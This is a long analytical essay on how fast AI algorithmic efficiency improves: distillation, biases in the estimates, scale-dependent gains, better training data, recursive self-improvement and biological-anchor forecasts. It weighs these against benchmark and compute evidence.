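Distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's output, makes catch-up look especially fast. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain is more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main 2025 analysis, although developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. Scher kept them because developers who are catching up can use existing models to save compute. Including them makes sense for estimating how soon other developers could reproduce an ability, but it could overstate how much distillation helps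 the leading developer reach a new one.

Post-training causes a similar problem. It can raise scores a lot, but there is too little public data on its compute to fit a trend. Most estimates count only pre-training compute and ignore the extra inference that reasoning models use. According to one comment on Scher's essay, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without. A method that counts only training compute treats the extra nine points as better efficiency, even though the user pays for more inference. Newer models may also be trained more on the skills that current benchmarks test, which would inflate the gains further.

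The statistical studies have a subtler weakness. The language-model formula from 2024 assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this could distort the result. If laboratories with better methods can compete using less data, their models will do better than their small training sets would suggest. The fitted formula will then understate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If laboratories with better methods tend to use more data, the error is reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second.

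Whitfill also compared the formula with controlled experiments, which keep methods fixed. β, the exponent for data, was about 0.37 in the experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so he calculated as a first pass that the rate could be nine times too high. Because this is an exponential growth rate, dividing it by nine would reduce 3× a year to 3^(1/9), or about 1.1×. He cautioned that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. The gains may also depend on the size of the training run, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues.

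Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every 8 months, the 3× estimate from inference prices, and a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay suggests that Amodei's figure may include engineering work that only keeps chips busy as clusters grow. If adding chips cuts utilisation from 60% to 40% and engineers restore it to 60%, a company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. Training compute already reflects that recovery, so multiplying it by the efficiency gain would count the recovery twice.

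The same essay compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small modern model that reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 600× in seven years. The essay attributes roughly 6× to hardware, which leaves 100×, or 1.9× a year, for better methods and data. This is a rough calculation for one pair of models at a low level of ability, but it is a useful check on the higher estimates. A rate of 10× a year would have produced a ten-million-fold gain over the same period.

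A figure near 3× a year is reasonable for pre-training up to 2023 if the bias Whitfill identified is small. Catch-up since then has probably been faster, and Scher's median of 16× is more believable than his mean of 60×. Neither figure gives a precise rate for progress at the frontier. Over five years, the low end of Anson Ho's interval compounds to a 32-fold gain and the high end to a 310-million-fold gain. Epoch AI's interval for growth in training compute is much narrower, at 4× to 6× a year, and its ends differ by less than a factor of eight over the same period.

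## Will algorithmic efficiency keep improving at its past rate?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates, as a best guess, that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year. At that rate, the methods used in DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those used in OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both models are Transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 represents word order differently and is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Ho doubted that such changes could account for a factor of a million. Where the rest of the gain came from matters for forecasts, because some sources of efficiency would run out if training compute stopped growing and others would not.

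### Gains that grow with scale

Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT looked for the source experimentally. They took a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and swapped individual components for alternatives, mostly older ones. They then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are small:

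| Improvement | Efficiency gain |
| --- | --- |
| Newer formula for the output of each artificial neuron | 1.17× |
| Newer way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |
| Rescaling signals before each step of the network, not after | 1.87× |
| Newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.87× |

Multiplying the separate gains doesn't reliably give the combined gain. Reversing four improvements together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects gives 3.43. Gundlach and his colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

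At this small scale, everything they tested came to 7.9×, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Published estimates add about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

The 2024 study of published language models had implied a gain of 22,000× by 2023, almost 300 times as much. The MIT team attributes the difference to a few improvements that raise efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones.

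The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the main example. In an early version of the results, which Ho describes, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Compute rose 30-fold between those points, so the gain grew as compute to the power

ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

If the same pattern holds up to 10²³ FLOP, the gain there is

26 × (10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

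This is the same order of magnitude as the early version's total of over 20,000×.

The gain grows because the Transformer's scaling law is steeper than the LSTM's. In the latest version, the Transformer's loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to compute to the power −0.067. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, which grows as C^0.39, close to the 0.42 above.

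The other large scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for more parameters. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind researchers recommended increasing parameters and data roughly equally. The two approaches are about equally efficient near 10²⁰ FLOP, but the newer one is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the MIT team's figure for the largest runs of 2023. Together, the Transformer and this change account for 88% of the total gain by 2023 on a logarithmic scale.

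The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which is its main weakness. The largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the 10²³ FLOP the estimate is for. The gap is more than six orders of magnitude for LSTMs, which the team trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Over such distances, small changes in the slopes greatly change the total gain. The 2026 conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total gain of 6,930× by 2023, and the latest text gives 3,360×. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller produces totals from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× from the 2024 study, so the experiments show how such a large gain could have arisen but can't confirm its size.

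LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale them than Transformers. On the other hand, the MIT team may have underestimated how much other gains depend on scale. It treated mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rose with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

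### What happens if compute stops growing

Forecasters usually treat compute and efficiency as separate trends and multiply them. If the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.42, part of the efficiency trend is a by-product of the compute trend:

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM |
| --- | --- |
| 5× | 2.0× |
| 3.6× | 1.7× |
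| 2.5× | 1.5× |
| none | none |

A slowdown in compute growth would therefore reduce the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing efficiency gains. Suppose growth in training compute fell from 5× to 2.5× a year. Growth in effective compute would fall from about 10× to 5× a year if efficiency kept improving at 2× a year, but to about 3.7× if efficiency gains depended on compute as in the table.

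Forethought, a research group, uses the early version of the MIT results to estimate that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower rate is an optimistic guide to future progress, because it comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't make again.

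The 2× a year in the top row of the table requires no new ideas. It measures how quickly the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows over a design that leading developers no longer use. The MIT team gives a similar example, in which developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extends a scaling law fitted to Transformers has already included this gain, and multiplying by it would count it twice.

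In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes disputes the idea that efficiency has been improving exponentially through a steady supply of better algorithms. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by perhaps 10× since 2018. Engineering work that makes a model run faster on given hardware has also helped, but the possible gain is limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

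One commenter challenged Byrnes by listing dozens of innovations that the MIT team hadn't tested, including a newer rule for adjusting parameters that might give a 2× gain by itself. Gundlach replied that these came after the period his team was trying to explain, which ended in 2023. The list therefore doesn't undermine the team's account of the past, but it does suggest that researchers are still finding new methods. Another commenter objected that Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms leaves out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which let models do mathematics and programming that earlier models couldn't. Byrnes discusses this separately because he doesn't think it can be expressed well as an efficiency gain. That is a fair reason to exclude it from a trend in training efficiency, but a forecast of models' abilities still has to account for it.

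### Better training data

Better data could explain much of the efficiency gain that better algorithms don't. Anson Ho of Epoch AI credits the best argument for this to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers once trained models on mostly unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily and add synthetic data, which other models generate for the tasks the developers care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

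Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different collections aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

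The combined gain was again smaller than the separate gains suggest. Changing data and recipe together improved efficiency 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× gives 44×. Both figures are far below the million-fold gain that 10× a year would produce over the same period. However, the experiment left out synthetic data, post-training and any benefit that appears only in larger models.

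The balance between data and algorithms may also differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful filtering. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that their method undervalues model research, much of which makes very large training runs stable enough to finish. Such work lets developers use more compute but doesn't reduce the amount needed for a small model.

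If data has been the main source of gains, keeping up the past rate depends on a supply that developers can partly exhaust. Most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages, and such selections can improve only so much. Synthetic data might remove that limit, but Patel and Han didn't test this.

Data nonetheless explains the most recent progress better than scale does. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms. He still wasn't convinced that data could account for the measured rate of progress, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models also found very fast progress.

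The line between data and algorithms is blurry. AlphaGo Zero's practice games were data, for example, but they existed only because DeepMind had found an algorithm that could produce them.

### Methods that developers keep to themselves

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the usual assumption that all developers have equally good methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

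log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that spread to everyone, and the developer term captures lasting advantages of one company. Since ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, any other advantage of 0.79 is worth ten times the compute. The researchers converted all the terms in this way:

| Source of difference | Equivalent in training compute |
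| --- | --- |
| Growth in compute of the best-scoring model | about 5,000× |
| Shared methods, from the first period to the last | 7.5× |
| Most efficient developer compared with small developers | 61× |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same developer (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41× |

They attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute.

The 5,000× estimate looks too high. The best-scoring models in the first and last periods were Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 250 times as much. If Mertens and colleagues overestimated GPT-4.5's compute, they attributed to scale some of the performance that came from better methods. But 250× is still much more than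 the 7.5× from shared methods, so compute remains the larger factor.

Private advantages mattered more for smaller models. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold during the period. Company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that fall. The 61× figure is for Microsoft, whose Phi models are small and rely heavily on synthetic data, so part of its advantage may come from data that resembles the test.

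These differences suggest that even without new discoveries, some developers could keep improving their efficiency by learning what the leaders know. A company that already uses the best methods would gain nothing from this. Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth slows, as scale-dependence also implies.

### AI that does AI research

All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI does more of it, better AI could find improvements faster, and those improvements would produce still better AI. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

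In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when progress would keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute, and both must increase fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do certain tasks, the rest of the research has to wait for people to do them. If it can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks.

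For efficiency, the test is whether each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles the work that AI can do with the same compute. Tadepalli estimates this from past growth rates, in continuous terms:

efficiency growth ÷ research growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

At these rates, efficiency grows about 2.5× a year and research staff 2.4×. The result is barely above the threshold of 1, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The equivalent figure for the share of tasks, which he derives from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

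Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them. He cautions that this is not a probability, because he chose the ranges and the data are noisy. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the efficiency rate. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

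Scale-dependence matters here because Tadepalli's model holds compute fixed. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, its continuous growth rate is 0.64 and the ratio falls to 0.74, so progress would slow down. With Anson Ho's figure of 10× a year, the ratio would be 2.7. Neither substitution is exact, because Tadepalli mainly uses the efficiency of running models, not training them. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments, either of which could hold back progress even if AI could do all the thinking.

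*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different calculation. It estimates that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more effective compute, and it assumes that research effort and efficiency both grow 3× a year. For progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore make AI research about 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate, based on what AI engineers say about their own productivity, is only 9%, though the effect appears to be strengthening. The conclusion that this falls short also depends on the efficiency rate. If efficiency grew 10× a year while research effort still grew 3×, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

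Reviewing the evidence made Ho think a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely, because fast efficiency gains seem to need growing compute. But Forethought points out that larger training runs could also make new kinds of improvement possible, so the past may be a poor guide to what AI researchers would find. Improvements in data may be easier to automate, since an AI system can train small models on different selections of text and keep the best selection. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

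Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how AI has affected its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

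The October account is stronger evidence about the rate, because it compares a measured index with its earlier trend. Both accounts can be true if AI is doing more of the work while each improvement takes more work to find. In that case, AI would be helping to maintain the past rate of progress without raising it.

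## Do forecasts of compute and efficiency predict capability?

Even exact forecasts of compute and algorithmic efficiency would not be enough to predict what AI will be able to do. We would also need to know how much ability each increase in effective compute adds, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about this from the same chart.

### Two readings of the same curve

In 2018, OpenAI found that compute was growing tenfold a year. More compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, at least on many existing tasks, so OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it urgent to work on safety and misuse. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might be near.

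Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the data on rapid compute growth could just as easily be a reason for pessimism about progress. Developers had used more compute than people assumed to reach what AI had achieved by 2018, so each increase in compute had produced less progress than people assumed. Garfinkel also thought compute could not keep growing that fast.

Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and people believe that compute is growing at the pace of Moore's law, 1.4× a year. A tenfold increase in compute then seems to raise ability by 6.8 units. If compute is really growing 10× a year, a tenfold increase raises it by only one unit. If growth later fell to 1.4× a year, ability would rise by 0.15 units a year.

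Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields usually worry when inputs rise quickly. In the pharmaceutical industry, for example, "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards) describes steady progress in developing new drugs despite exponentially growing research budgets. He wanted a clear reason for treating AI differently. He also noted that the chart covers only the best-funded projects, so it has little bearing on progress if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

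OpenAI's reading is right only if compute keeps growing and larger runs keep producing valuable gains. Garfinkel's is right only if compute is the main driver of progress, its growth slows soon, and nothing else replaces it as the main driver.

Growth in training compute did slow. According to Carey, Brockman told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for another five years using proven hardware. If it had, there would have been a training run about 2,000 times the size of GPT-4's by March 2023. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise faster, by 14 points a year after September 2024 compared with about 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024. Garfinkel correctly expected compute growth to slow, but progress has so far not slowed with it as he predicted. He did make an exception for "major changes to the status quo",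 though, and reasoning models may count as one.

### Thresholds based on the brain

Garfinkel described one way to argue for short timelines without assuming anything about past returns. A forecaster would have to estimate the compute needed to match the human brain, show that this much compute will be available before growth stops, and argue that it is nearly enough to build systems that can do much of what people do. Faster growth in compute would then bring the arrival of such systems forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing.

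Forecasts of this kind are decades old. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated speed to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and that in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

Carey based his thresholds on training instead of speed. He asked how much compute it would take to simulate a brain for 18 years, long enough for a person to grow up. The median of the published estimates he used was 10¹⁸ FLOP/s:

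10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 18 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds a year ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

AlphaGo Zero needed about 285 years' worth of Go games to become superhuman, so the second threshold is the cost of simulating a brain for that long. The third is the cost of simulating the evolution of nervous systems, with 10²⁵ neurons running for a billion years.

| What the compute would simulate | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
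| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 years of a brain, lowest estimate | 1.7 × 10²² | 1/29,000 |
| 18 years of a brain, median estimate | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times |
| 285 years of a brain, median estimate | 9 × 10²⁷ | 18 times |
| 18 years of a brain, highest estimate | 5.7 × 10³³ | 11 million times |
| Evolution of the brain | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | at least 600 trillion times |

Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than the evolution threshold suggests, because human designers can supply a learning algorithm that evolution had to find. He could not tell whether AGI would come before or after the Go threshold. It might come later because general intelligence should take more examples to learn than Go does. It might come earlier because AI can start from existing knowledge, and because simulating a brain may be an inefficient way to reproduce what it does.

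If the 2018 trend had continued, training runs would have reached the median 18-year threshold by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 came within about 12% of that threshold in July 2025. If the threshold marked a change in ability, Grok 4 should have stood out from models trained with less compute. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 146.9, about the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Transformer reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had.

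That doesn't refute Carey, because his threshold assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain, with similar built-in knowledge and similar data. A compute figure can't show whether any of these conditions holds. In 2020, GPT-3 used 18 times as much compute as the lowest estimate, but its abilities were nowhere near those of an 18-year-old.

Total compute also doesn't show how a system balances size against data. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, pointed out that an animal has to live twice as long to get twice as much data. Developers face different constraints, so they may have no reason to copy the brain's balance, and a model could match the brain's total compute with a very different one.

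### Biological anchors and the efficiency rate

Cotra turned thresholds into a full forecast in 2020. Her target was transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, she used six "biological anchors", or hypotheses about how much compute it took to "train" the human brain. One counts the computation in a single lifetime and another counts all of evolution. She gave each a weight, then projected efficiency, hardware prices and spending to find when developers could afford the required compute. In simplified form:

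years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained each year

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, puts the distance from GPT-3 at about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow about 3.6× a year, which would cover that distance in about 22 years. The measured rate since then has been 10.7× a year, which would cover it in less than 12. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200% a year in Epoch AI's data.

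The table starts from GPT-3 in 2020. It varies only efficiency and keeps growth in training compute at 3.6× a year, the measured figure in the blog post.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7× | 2038 |
| 2× (low end of Anson Ho's range) | 7.2× | 2034 |
| 3× (Epoch AI's earlier estimate) | 10.8× | 2032 |
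| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 36× | 2028 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 180× | 2025 |

The last date has already passed, so either efficiency has not grown 50× a year or twelve orders of magnitude are not enough. Assuming that training compute grows 5× a year instead of 3.6× would bring the 2032 date forward by about a year and a half, while varying the efficiency rate across its plausible range moves it by almost nine years.

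Cotra had warned that she spent less time on efficiency than on any other part of her model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency on ImageNet doubled every 16 months, then assumed a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed a faster rate, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and efficiency improves faster on hard ones. That may be right, but rates measured on hard targets are also the least reliable.

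Astral Codex Ten also reports that a related model predicts AGI in 2030 after John Crox revised it in 2025 using Epoch AI's growth rates. Those rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI models in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Nobody has measured that requirement, and the agreement between the 2030 date and many people's current expectations is not an independent check on it.

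In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that her 2020 model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Two years later she put the chance by 2036 at 35%, and her median had moved to about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. Progress had also been surprisingly fast. The ten-year change in her median owed a lot to her judgment about what the compute would have to achieve, as well as to new data on how much compute there would be.

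Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method even though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard. His title describes a modest use for it, showing that a range of dates is plausible. But the bounds can also be wrong, and Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

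### Testing compute against benchmark scores

Benchmarks allow a more direct test, because researchers can fit a curve to older models and check whether newer ones follow it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of open-weight models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, whatever post-training they use. They fitted the curve so that 98% of models would fall on or below it, which keeps a few outliers from setting the limit. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

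They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If the limit had not changed, 98% of the newer models should again have scored on or below the curve. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, those covering science questions, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. In mathematics, more new models than expected scored above the curve, and the same was true to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions.

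The error of under 2% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is based on how many models beat the limit, not on how far the predicted scores were from the real ones. A flat line that ignored compute missed the 98% target by an average of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, while the S-curve missed by 2.2. The main test also covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it did not extrapolate to larger models. However, when Zhang and colleagues tested 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, the old limits mostly held except in mathematics.

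The difference between mathematics and knowledge is especially clear in small models. The table gives the estimated best score for a 13-billion-parameter model at the beginning and end of the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 15% | 52% |

A small model has limited room to store facts, so larger models keep an advantage on MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, better training let small models approach the top score. Part of the gain may come from training small models on much more data, which increases compute but not model size.

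Compute also predicts capability well when methods stay similar. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, all released within eight months, and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

Epoch AI's scores support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3.1 model and was trained on a similar amount of text, so its training used about 50 times as much compute. It scores 13.6 ECI points higher, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, somewhat more than expected at that rate. This comparison is rough because the smallest Llama's score is uncertain by several points.

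### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its training compute, but many people found it disappointing. Six months later, GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 138 for GPT-4.5, and probably used less training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 35 times as much compute to match GPT-5.

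The difference came largely from new post-training methods for reasoning, which gave the same performance with about a tenth as much pre-training. Epoch AI explains that applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek make a cleaner comparison. Both started from the same pre-trained model, so pre-training compute can't explain any of the difference in their scores. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and scores 133. DeepSeek-R1, which added training in reasoning, came out less than a month later and scores 140.

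In these cases, ability did not rise with the compute used in the final training run, but it may still have risen with total compute. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI's table of compute estimates doesn't include it, so the table doesn't show whether that prediction was correct.

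### How much computation a test allows

Reasoning models can also use more computation while they answer. A score therefore depends on both the model and the inference budget, which is the amount of computation that testers allow for each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models far larger budgets than usual, summarised the models' earlier work when it became too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt.

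| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

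The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since any correct submission counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the attempts, the testers told the model whether each answer was right, which a user with a hard question usually can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

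Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Measuring progress at a small fixed budget can therefore understate it. If budgets grow from year to year, the trend combines the effects of better models and more computation per answer. Forecasts based only on training compute can't separate these effects.

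### Which predictions are well founded

Forecasts of error on familiar kinds of data have the best support, because scaling laws describe that quantity directly. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out how it relates to other measures. If a question requires T correct tokens in a row and L is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, then

accuracy ≈ e^(−L × T)

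When errors are rare, the error rate is about L × T, so halving the errors means halving that part of the loss. With the exponent from the Chinchilla study, this takes about 90 times as much compute. If compute grows 5× a year, developers would need 2.8 years.

Whether that counts as fast depends on what people want from the model. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong 1% of the time, and the rate falls to 0.5%. Its success on ten-step tasks rises only from 90% to 95%, but the longest task it can finish half the time doubles, from 69 steps to 138. Garfinkel's diminishing returns and OpenAI's rapid gains could both accurately describe the same improvement.

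However, the formula can't explain how quickly abilities have grown. The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months. If each doubling took 90 times as much effective compute, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of about three million a year, far beyond any estimate. Most of the growth must come from things the formula leaves out, such as reasoning and the ability to notice and correct a mistake.

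Benchmark scores are reasonably predictable in the middle of the range. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro. If the same held on another test, a score of 40% would rise to about 60%, which testers could easily detect. A score of 1% would rise to about 2%, which is one extra right answer on a 100-question test. Because changes at the bottom of the range are so hard to detect, a forecaster can't tell when scores will start to rise steeply. Even in the middle, predictions depend on methods staying similar and the inference budget staying the same.

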